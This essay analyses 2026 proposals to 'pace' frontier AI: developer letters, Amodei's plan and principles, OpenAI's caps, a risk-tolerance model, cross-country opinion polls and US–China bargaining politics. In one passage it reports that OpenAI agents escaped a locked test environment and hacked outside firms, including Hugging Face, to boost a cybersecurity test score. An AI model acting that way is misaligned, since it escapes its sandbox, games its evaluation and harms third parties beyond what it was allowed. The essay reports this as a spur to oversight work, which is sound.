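# Can one country's risk tolerance set the pace of AI for every market?

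## What a pacing regime is and where national risk tolerance enters it

A pacing regime is a set of rules that delay the development or release of more capable AI until developers meet stated safety conditions. The rules apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies in a few countries build these models, but people in almost every country use them. A government that slows its own developers therefore also affects people abroad who had no say in the decision and may weigh the technology's risks and benefits differently.

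Proposals to slow AI go back at least to 2023. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early plan that tied pauses in development to tests for dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In 2026 people at the leading companies took up a milder version of the idea and called it pacing.

### What the developers proposed in 2026

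On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI laboratories, including senior executives, published a statement entitled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. The statement, reprinted in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, asks Washington to support an international effort because every company and country faces strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard term for a situation in which each player does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer that nobody raced. The Decoder's *Frontier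 AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories asked for the ability to slow development but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

A recent accident had heightened concern. A week before the letter, according to Axios, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction) had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the model-hosting firm Hugging Face, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

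Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic and a signatory of the letter, turned the request into a plan in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for it. One was the Hugging Face incident. The other was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he thought had speeded up progress drastically since about the summer. His plan has three steps:

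1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps to its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines training as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors to do, so governments would have to support it.
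3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach terms with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

A company can take the first step alone, and Anthropic did. The third depends on China, and Amodei is asking for China's cooperation while trying to keep it behind. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, restates the plan as coordination with China on safety combined with continued export controls. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he would restrict: advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, and the unauthorised copying of American models' abilities.

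Under pacing, as Amodei uses the word, companies keep training and improving models but leave longer intervals for safety work and for outsiders to confirm that it has been done. Critics and some supporters assume that pacing would stop more than this. Amodei calls an outright pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

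### What the companies have done since

OpenAI matched the evaluator pledge almost immediately, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* also reports Elon Musk's endorsement. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, have had near-employee access at Anthropic since mid-October. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect.

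On 30 November Anthropic went further, revealing that it had delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's defence that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make later models more capable.

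Outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins, and that the company released new models in September and November. The newsletter concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, a delay of more than a month. The delay was therefore probably real, but it is weak evidence about what Anthropic would do if waiting meant losing its place to a rival.

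OpenAI responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), a developer would have to show that it could handle the risks of one tier of capability before moving to the next, but OpenAI does not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

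Amodei wants a US statute based on five principles. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists them as compulsory risk assessment, outside testing and audit, embedded evaluators, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend, before a much stronger model may help to improve its successors, and safety standards that rise with a model's capability. UA.News reports that, for the last principle, he considered a cap on the computing power companies devote to raising capabilities, but preferred a ban on training or deploying models above a set capability without adequate safeguards.

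None of this is law. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, as Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, although the Democrats who take over Congress in January are more receptive. Any statute would also need a way to measure the frontier, and the writer Nathan Lambert, a guest on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, doubts that anyone can do this. OpenAI proposes perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next stretch of text. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate it differently and that their figures are hard to compare.

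### Development and deployment

Development means building and training a model, and deployment means offering it to users in a market. A company trains a model in one place and then sells it or offers it for download in many markets, so how many markets a government's decision affects depends on whether it restricts development or deployment. If the United States stops a training run, the model does not exist and nobody in Brazil or Kenya can buy it, but if it forbids only the model's release to Americans, the company may still sell it in both countries.

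A limit on training binds only the developers whom the government can reach, so a foreign competitor may still build a similar model. A limit on release can extend to other markets if the company holds the model back everywhere. It can also fail at home if someone abroad publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download and run.

Whether AI development slows at all depends on what a policy restricts. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares government limits on what goes into new models, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research, with a policy that lets laboratories keep building but has them hold finished models longer for safety tests. The article does not count the second policy as pacing, because capabilities grow inside the laboratory as fast as before. Musk seems to expect something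 close to the second policy. According to Outlook India, he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

After training a new model, a company can use it internally before releasing it to customers. If AI increasingly builds AI, a ban on sales would not restrict this internal use, which is the fastest part of the process. Amodei's proposals have moved towards regulating this stage. His earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued, in Outlook India's summary, for government power to intervene in the deployment of dangerous systems. Under the November principles, the authorities could also halt training and internal use. That would give one country's regulator much more power, since its decisions would determine what the rest of the world can eventually buy from American companies.

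Such a regulator's reach over the world's AI development depends on where the computing power is. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power for AI, China has 15 percent and the European Union has about 5 percent. These figures are undated and come from an opinion article, so they are reliable only as orders of magnitude. ChinaTalk estimates that China is about six to seven months behind the United States in capability. An American limit on training would thus cover most of the world's AI hardware and every current leader, but not China, the one country close enough to catch up. Most other governments have no frontier developer to restrain, so they can regulate what their citizens use but not whether a model gets built.

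### When a country goes ahead

Risk tolerance is the highest chance of serious harm that a country accepts in return for the expected benefits of a technology. A simple rule makes this exact. Let G be what a country expects to gain from faster AI, p the probability that faster AI leads to catastrophe, and L the loss if it does. The country goes ahead if

G > p × L

and slows down otherwise. All three quantities compare the fast path with a slower one. G is therefore the value of having the technology sooner, which is easy to underrate. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. And p is the additional danger that comes from haste, which is smaller than the danger of AI as such.

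Suppose two countries, A and B, agree that faster AI carries a 5 percent chance of losing 100 units of value, so the expected loss is 5 for each. Faster AI is worth 3 to A, perhaps because A is rich and its people fear for their jobs. It is worth 8 to B, which may be short of doctors and teachers or anxious to overtake a rival. A therefore slows down while B does not, and neither has made a mistake.

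Dividing the gain by the loss gives each country's risk tolerance, which is 3 percent for A and 8 percent for B. The countries choose differently when the probability lies between those figures. Below 3 percent both go ahead, and above 8 percent both slow down without needing a treaty.

Countries can also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose C and D would each gain 4 from faster AI and lose 100 in a catastrophe, but C puts the probability at 6 percent and D at 2 percent.

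| Country | Gain from faster AI | Probability of catastrophe | Loss | Expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5% | 100 | 5 | Slows |
| B | 8 | 5% | 100 | 5 | Goes ahead |
| C | 4 | 6% | 100 | 6 | Slows |
| D | 4 | 2% | 100 | 2 | Goes ahead |

From outside, the dispute between C and D looks like the one between A and B, with one government urging caution while the other carries on. But C and D disagree about how large the risk is, and evidence on that question includes incident reports, tests of dangerous capabilities and the findings of embedded evaluators. Because both tolerate a 4 percent risk, they would make the same choice if they came to share an estimate. A and B already agree that the risk is 5 percent, so the same evidence may not change what either does. They would make the same choice only if it pushed their estimate above 8 percent or below 3 percent.

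Evidence that strong is hard to find for an event that has never happened. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, cited in The Korea Times, puts the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent. This is an estimate of the whole danger, and the rule needs the part that a slower pace would remove, so the figure doesn't settle the matter even though it looks high enough to stop both A and B. In his November essay, Amodei argues that the probability isn't fixed, because it depends on how carefully developers build. The objection is sound and fits the rule, since careful work lowers p. If B could make fast development safe enough, even A would have reason to go ahead. A government therefore has to judge its developers' competence as well as the technology.

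The rule treats a country as a single mind, yet 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast while their president wants to win the race, according to an AP-NORC poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) for the first point. The rule also requires the loss to be finite. Anyone who regards human extinction as infinitely bad will refuse any gamble that risks it, however small the probability and however large the benefit to B.

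A catastrophe that starts in B may not stay there. If an accident in B's laboratories would harm A as much as B, then by slowing down A gives up a gain of 3 and may still face an expected loss of 5 from models that it did not build and cannot inspect. So A has a reason to care about B's pace. It could set an example and count on B's dependence on A's research, bar products that break its rules from its market, withhold the chips that B needs, pay B to wait, offer to trade one limit for another, or look for a few uses of AI that both would prohibit. B will resist some of these more than others; Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any agreement that fixes it permanently in second place. Which of these routes, if any, could make A's choice binding on B?

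## What people in the United States, China and other countries think about AI

No poll measures a country's risk tolerance directly. Most international surveys cover simpler questions, such as whether products that use AI make people nervous. The answers still give some idea of how much Americans differ from the other people an American slowdown would affect. The difference is very large on everyday uses of AI. In 2026, 85 percent of Chinese respondents and 38 percent of Americans told the polling company Ipsos that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks (Malay Mail, 2026).

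The Chinese public expects more from AI than the American public does, but the two give much more similar answers when researchers ask about regulation. China's higher expectations therefore may not mean that its public would refuse a slowdown that Americans would welcome.

### What the international surveys asked

For the 2025 edition of its annual AI Monitor, Ipsos (2025) interviewed 23,216 adults under 75 online in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April. Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements such as that AI products made them nervous, that AI products made them excited, and that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. A person could agree with all three. In the 2026 edition, which covered 32 countries, an average of 55 percent of respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, with 70 percent in Malaysia and 44 percent in Western Europe.

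Ipsos left China out of the 2025 edition it published, but gave its Chinese data to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The institute's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics, reports that respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI, and that fewer than half in either country were nervous about it. About 78 percent of Chinese respondents expected AI to save them time, compared with 56 percent worldwide.

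The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, used a different method. Its report, *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), covers 25 countries but not China. Pew interviewed 28,333 people outside the United States between January and April 2025, by telephone in most rich countries and face to face in most poorer ones, and surveyed 5,023 Americans in June. It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34 percent were more concerned, 16 percent were more excited and 42 percent were equally both.

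The broadest survey comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including China. In emerging economies, 57 percent of respondents trusted AI systems, compared with 39 percent in advanced ones. Acceptance of AI was higher in both groups, at 84 and 65 percent respectively.

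The table below combines the Ipsos and Pew results. All figures are percentages from 2025 except the one for China. A dash means the pollster did not survey the country or did not publish the figure.

| Country | More benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos) | Nervous (Ipsos) | Excited (Ipsos) | More concerned than excited (Pew) | More excited than concerned (Pew) | Trust own government to regulate AI (Ipsos / Pew) |
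|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42 | 64 | 38 | 50 | 10 | 31 / 44 |
| China | 85 (2026) | – | – | – | – | – |
| India | 67 | 65 | 65 | 19 | 16 | 65 / 89 |
| Indonesia | 85 | 43 | 80 | 32 | 14 | 76 / 74 |
| Germany | 49 | 46 | 45 | 29 | 17 | 49 / 70 |
| Britain | 43 | 61 | 37 | 39 | 13 | 39 / 57 |

Americans are more worried about AI than Indonesians in both the Ipsos and Pew surveys, but the size of the gap depends heavily on who conducts the survey and how. In the Ipsos survey, 80 percent of Indonesians were excited about AI, 42 points more than Americans. In Pew's survey, only 14 percent were mainly excited, 4 points more than Americans. Pew let people answer "equally concerned and excited", and about half of Indonesians did. Pew also reached people without an internet connection, so wording alone may not explain the difference.

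People in English-speaking countries stand out for their pessimism about AI. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, the five countries where people were most nervous about AI were Australia, India, Canada, the United States and Ireland, with Britain just behind. But countries do not divide neatly into a fearful West and a hopeful East. In Pew's survey, Germans were slightly less likely than Indonesians to be mainly concerned, and South Korea, a rich country, had the smallest share of mainly concerned people, at 16 percent. Only 29 percent of Japanese told Ipsos that AI made them nervous.

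The share of Britons who said AI products excited them fell from 37 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. American opinion has moved less. The share of Americans who saw more benefits than drawbacks was 37 percent in 2023, 39 in 2024, 42 in 2025 and 38 in 2026. By this measure, Americans were about as positive in 2026 as in 2023, even though AI models improved rapidly over those three years.

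### Why some countries expect more from AI

Ipsos offers two explanations, which correspond to different parts of the rule for when a country goes ahead. One is economic. The countries most excited about AI tend to be those where most people think it will help their economy, so they expect a larger gain. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that in 2026 Americans were the most likely of 32 publics to think AI would make their country's economy worse. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 result in which 67 percent of Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs and disrupt industries, while more than 60 percent of people in India, Nigeria, Japan and South Korea expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed.

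The other explanation is trust in government. Only 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure in the 2025 Ipsos survey. Trust was also high in many of the countries where people were most excited about AI. People who expect competent regulation may think serious harm is less likely, which lowers the probability in the rule even if they fear the same accidents as everyone else.

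These explanations lead to different predictions about what would change people's minds. If Indians are keen because they expect jobs, a report about a dangerous model may leave them just as keen. If Americans are worried because they think nobody is in charge, a credible regulator might make them more willing to go ahead. But both explanations rest on comparisons between countries, and people in a country with high trust and high hopes for AI may simply be optimistic about most things.

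Neither explanation has much to do with catastrophe. A person can love a translation app and still think that a company should not train a system it cannot control. Someone who dislikes chatbots because they write bad essays may have no opinion about human extinction. The surveys therefore measure expected gains more than tolerance for the risks that pacing is supposed to reduce.

### Americans on regulation and the race with China

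Surveys of Americans come closer to the choice a slowdown would involve. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026 on how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Forty-three percent called it extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too important or not important at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important, by 54 to 34 percent. The gap by age was larger, with 56 percent of people over 64 giving one of those answers compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

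Pew did not ask about the risks of leading in AI, so its survey doesn't show how much danger Americans would accept to stay ahead. In that survey, 77 percent said it was at least somewhat important for the United States to lead. In the AP-NORC poll cited in the previous section, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast. If the two polls measured the same public, at least 41 percent of Americans must hold both views, because the two shares add up to 141 percent. These people want AI to slow down and want their country to stay ahead. They can have both only under an arrangement that also slows China, unless they think the American lead is large enough for the United States to slow down alone and remain ahead.

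Most Americans do not think that the United States leads China in AI. In the same Pew Research Center survey, 36 percent said that China was more advanced, 12 percent said that the United States was, 18 percent said that they were about equal, and most of the rest were unsure. The most common answer contradicts the estimate in the previous section, which puts China six to seven months behind. Americans who wrongly believe that China leads may see a pause as giving up the race, when it would mean giving up part of a lead. Pew did not ask whether people would change their minds if they learned who was ahead.

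Stanford HAI reports that 41 percent of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, while 27 percent thought it would go too far. The remaining third or so were unsure. Concern about too little regulation was the more common view in all 50 states. This is considerable support for stricter rules, but so many people are undecided that a campaign could move opinion substantially either way.

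### An experiment on safety and innovation

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested which trade-offs people make. They ran the same experiment in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025, with 14,239 respondents, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. They used quotas to match each sample to the country's population by age, gender and education.

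They used a conjoint experiment, a method that market researchers also use to find out which features of a product matter to buyers. Respondents saw two imaginary proposals for regulating AI side by side and picked the one they preferred. Each proposal had three features with two possible versions:

- **Objective:** promote innovation or protect safety.
- **Authority:** leave regulation to government or to the technology companies.
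- **Level:** make rules nationally or internationally.

This gives eight possible proposals. Suppose a person must choose between one that puts safety first under a national government and one that puts innovation first under international rules that companies write themselves. Someone who picks the government's proposal might care about safety, distrust companies or dislike international rules, and researchers can't tell which from a single choice. But because the features vary from pair to pair, they can pool thousands of choices and compare how often people pick proposals that favour safety with how often they pick those that favour innovation, averaging over the other features.

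People chose proposals that put safety first about 56 percent of the time and other proposals about 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. These figures understate the preference for safety because some pairs offered no choice between objectives. If the researchers assigned the versions independently and with equal probability, as is usual, both proposals had the same objective in half of the pairs. Safety-first proposals would then have to win about 62 percent of the other half to reach 56 percent overall, since the average of 50 and 62 is 56. Proposals with government authority or international rules also won more often, but by only about 3 points each.

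The experiment covered AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each topic respondents read a balanced account of its benefits and risks, and the order of the topics varied at random. The preference for safety was about equally strong in all three. The countries differed more:

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or companies | National or international rules |
|---|---|---|---|
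| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| China | No significant preference | Government | National |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| Brazil | Safety, less strongly | Companies, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety, less strongly | No clear preference | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
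| Britain | Safety, strongly | Government | International |

Chinese respondents also chose safety somewhat more often, but the p-value was 0.072. If they had no preference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, which is above the conventional 5% cutoff. This result does not show that the Chinese are indifferent to safety or that they prefer innovation. With about two thousand respondents, the experiment would probably have detected a preference as strong as the British or American one, so the Chinese preference for safety is probably weak or absent.

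Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States. It was lowest in India and South Africa, but still well above the midpoint of the scale. People in China are enthusiastic about AI products but evidently still want developers to be regulated. They appear to want a national government in charge of the technology, but to be less insistent than Americans that it put safety ahead of progress.

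In the same experiment, respondents who thought AI riskier or harder to predict had a stronger preference for safety, whereas being on the political left or right made no difference. This suggests that people disagree partly about how dangerous AI is, and better evidence could in principle narrow that disagreement. However, the researchers did not vary these beliefs at random, and people who dislike AI for some other reason may also call it risky.

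People with high incomes, high levels of education and managerial or professional jobs cared less about safety than others did, but still preferred it to innovation. A similar gap separates the American public from specialists. Stanford HAI cites a 2024 Pew study in which 69 percent of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the economy over the next 20 years, compared with 21 percent of the public. The people who advise governments on the pace of AI may well be more tolerant of risk than the public.

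### Safety is not the same as delay

This experiment comes closest to asking Americans and Chinese the same question about a slowdown, but it did not ask about one directly. Nobody told respondents that safety would mean waiting longer for better models. A rule that puts safety first in policing might require an officer to check every face-recognition match, which need not delay the training of any model. Respondents also did not have to consider what a rival would do while their own country waited.

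The wording of the options can reverse a poll's result. Stanford HAI reproduces a survey by Ipsos and Google in which 58 percent of respondents chose "advancing science, medicine, and other fields" and 41 percent chose "protecting industries through regulation". The figures appear to come from the poll described in Ipsos' *Our Life With AI 2025 Topline* (2026), which covered about 21,000 adults in 21 countries, not including China, in September and October 2025. The first option named medicine, the second offered to protect industries rather than people, and neither mentioned safety. Google, which sells AI, paid for the poll. Lundgren and Tallberg's plainer options are better evidence of what people value, although they also don't mention what people would give up by choosing either one.

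Pollsters would learn more by asking people in both countries whether their own country should delay more capable models until developers meet stated safety conditions. They would tell half of the respondents to assume that the other country also delays, and the other half to assume that it carries on. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much of the opposition to a slowdown comes from rivalry.

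### How far the Chinese and American answers can be trusted

Some of the apparent optimism in poorer countries comes from the kind of people who answer online surveys. In 2025, 67 percent of Indian respondents told Ipsos that they had a good understanding of what AI is. Pew interviewed Indians in person that spring and found that only 14 percent had heard or read a lot about AI and 32 percent a little. Another 35 percent had heard nothing, and 19 percent did not answer. In Indonesia, 91 percent of Ipsos respondents claimed a good understanding, while 43 percent of Pew respondents had never heard of AI. The two surveys must have reached different groups, and the Ipsos respondents are likely to be younger, better educated and more urban than the population as a whole. Pew found that young people and heavy internet users were more excited about AI almost everywhere.

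Adjusting for age and education helps but may not be enough. The Melbourne researchers say the differences they found between countries remain after such an adjustment. Yet more than 80 percent of employees in their Indian, Chinese and Nigerian samples said they regularly used AI at work, and Stanford HAI points out that data on whole populations show the opposite pattern, with higher AI use in richer countries. An Indian office worker who takes surveys online may differ from a farmer of the same age in ways that weighting cannot remove. Pew did not survey China, so there is no similar check on how far Chinese online respondents differ from the rest of the population.

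Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. This would inflate the 85 percent figure, because the safe answer is to agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. A conjoint experiment reduces the problem, because respondents choose between two proposals without revealing which feature decided their choice. Chinese respondents still put less weight on safety than Americans did, which suggests that at least part of the difference is sincere. But they also preferred government control and national rules, as cautious citizens would be expected to, and the experiment cannot distinguish sincere agreement from caution.

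According to the "last bus" argument, people can be sincerely enthusiastic about AI because they fear being left behind, much as people run for the last bus of the night because they are afraid of having to walk home. Someone who expects early users of AI to benefit and everyone else to be ruined has good reason to learn it quickly and to tell a pollster that it is useful. Gillespie and colleagues found that half of employees felt they would be left behind if they did not use AI. That figure covers all 47 countries, so it supports the argument in general but does not show that such fear is stronger in China.

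The argument matters for pacing because the fear of being left behind depends on what others do. Country B in the previous section expected to gain 8 from faster AI and to lose 5 through the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that 3 of the 8 come from better medicine and schools, and 5 from not falling behind A. While A races, B goes ahead. If A credibly slows down too, B's gain falls to 3, less than its expected loss, so B prefers to wait. If all 8 came from medicine and schools, B would go ahead whatever A did. Both versions of B would appear enthusiastic in responses to Ipsos' statements about benefits and excitement.

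People can become more worried about AI without becoming less enthusiastic about it, as Indians did between 2024 and 2025. The share of Indians whom AI products made nervous rose by 14 points, from 51 to 65 percent, the sharpest increase in any country that Ipsos surveyed. Part of this was a rebound, as the figure had been 58 percent in 2023. From 2024 to 2025, excitement also rose by 2 points, and the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 5. A government that expects growing fear to produce support for a slowdown could therefore be wrong.

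### Whose rules people would trust

People who want stricter AI rules may still not want another country to write them. Pew asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted various authorities to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 percent trusted their own government and 53 percent the European Union, but only 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent China. In Germany, 70 percent trusted their own government and 33 percent the United States, while in Britain the figures were 57 and 37 percent. In India, 64 percent trusted the United States, but 89 percent trusted their own government.

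Much of this reflects general feelings about the countries, since people who like a country tend to trust it on AI. It also predates the Hugging Face incident and the 2026 pacing proposals, which may have changed opinions in either direction. But the results suggest that people abroad would react differently to the same safety rule if it came from Washington rather than a wider group of countries. Gillespie and colleagues found that 76 percent of people expected international laws on AI, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that five of the seven publics they surveyed preferred international rules to national ones. The exceptions were the Americans and the Chinese, whose governments would have to agree on any limit for it to cover the leading developers.

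Indonesians and South Africans trusted China to regulate AI more than they trusted the United States, and Nigerians trusted both equally, at 79 percent. In Mexico, which depends heavily on trade with the United States, 38 percent trusted China and 24 percent trusted the United States.

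## How public attitudes become government positions, and where they do not

A public that wants slower AI can affect other countries only through its government, which has to bargain with foreign governments while keeping its domestic supporters. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). At the first level, negotiators from two countries reach a tentative agreement. At the second, each negotiator takes the agreement home, where the people who must approve it can accept or reject it but can't amend it without reopening the bargaining with the other country.

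Putnam defines a country's win-set as all the agreements that would pass at home. A deal has to lie in both countries' win-sets, so if they do not overlap, no deal is possible.

Acceptance at home need not involve a vote. A trade union that refuses to cooperate with an austerity programme can cause the agreement behind it to fail, and in 1930 the Japanese armed forces had a special role in approving a naval treaty. The theory therefore covers China as well as the United States. It also covers AI companies if a government cannot carry out its promises without their help.

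### A narrow win-set as an advantage and an obstacle

Suppose that country A, the cautious country from the first section, and country B, the less cautious one, negotiate how long developers in both countries must wait before training a more capable model. A's legislature would reject a wait of less than 3 months as not worth the trouble, and B's would reject a wait of more than 9 months. Within those limits, A wants the wait to be as long as possible and B wants it short, and the negotiators agree on the midpoint, 6 months.

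| Longest wait B's legislature would accept | Waits both countries could accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 3 to 9 months | 6 months |
| 5 months | 3 to 5 months | 4 months |
| 2 months | None | No deal |

When B's legislature lowers its limit from 9 months to 5, B's negotiator gets a better deal. She can truthfully say that she would like to offer more but her legislature would reject it. American negotiators made this argument in the Panama Canal talks, warning the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to approve the treaty. But if the limit falls to 2 months, the talks fail, even if both leaders personally want an agreement. A negotiator who exaggerates her limits can accidentally cause the same failure.

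A narrow win-set also makes promises less reliable. Putnam distinguishes between a government that breaks an agreement for its own gain and one that cannot get the agreement approved at home. He calls the second case involuntary defection. Inspectors can help deter cheating, but they cannot prevent involuntary defection, such as when a president loses a vote in Congress.

International pressure can also help a faction at home. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to lift controls on its oil prices. Putnam found that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and that the summit enabled it to win. A slowdown of AI would similarly need people in Washington and Beijing who wanted one for their own reasons.

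### A worried American public and a voluntary accord

In September 2026, when most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, President Trump signed an accord on AI with the heads of six companies. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) names them as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities through internal controls and dedicated teams, work with outside auditors, and set up independent committees to oversee the teams. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), Trump called the accord morally binding and maintains that nobody can put the brakes on AI.

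These commitments now have dates, but none of them obliges a company to slow down. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on keeping America's lead. The force told the laboratories to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Under the schedule that followed on 3 December, the companies are to hire their external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

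The administration also does more than its rhetoric suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposed licensing system for releasing advanced models as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the administration's current reviews are. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, arguing that the public must be able to oversee such reviews (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The government may therefore already be able to delay a release, although it refuses to make delay a policy.

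### Why public worry has not become policy

Many Americans worry about AI without voting on it. In an NBC exit poll cited in International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, but the campaign was mostly about data centres. Candidates and outside groups spent $173 million on advertisements about them, almost all negative. Voters also passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres, though Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the measures were in Ohio and some only changed zoning or approval rules. Hashim (2026), who favours strong regulation, also concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few votes outside certain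 local contests.

A voter who objects to a data centre may be thinking of her electricity bill. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion in American data centre capacity, so her vote could still slow AI. But such a ban would not be a pacing regime, because it would end when the local dispute ended, whether or not the models had become safer.

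Party politics is a second obstacle. Republicans, who have controlled both chambers for two years, have concentrated on supporting innovation, while Democrats promise safeguards. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, the delaying tactic that lets 41 senators block most bills. Trump can still veto whatever passes, as *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) notes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

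A treaty with China would need the same 67 Senate votes, and a president willing to negotiate it. A president can make a less formal deal alone, but China's negotiators know that a successor can drop it just as easily.

The AI industry is divided over regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million for candidates friendly to AI, received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The fund lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina. Anthropic gave at least $20 million to Public First, a rival fund that wants more regulation. Members of Congress have less reason to fear the industry's money than they did a year ago. Trump's attachment to the industry may matter more, since he believes it drives the stock market.

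Trump says that the country that leads in AI "wins" and that regulation could let China overtake the United States. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes his adviser David Sacks as saying that China had "already rejected" a slower pace, and that nobody could verify its promises anyway.

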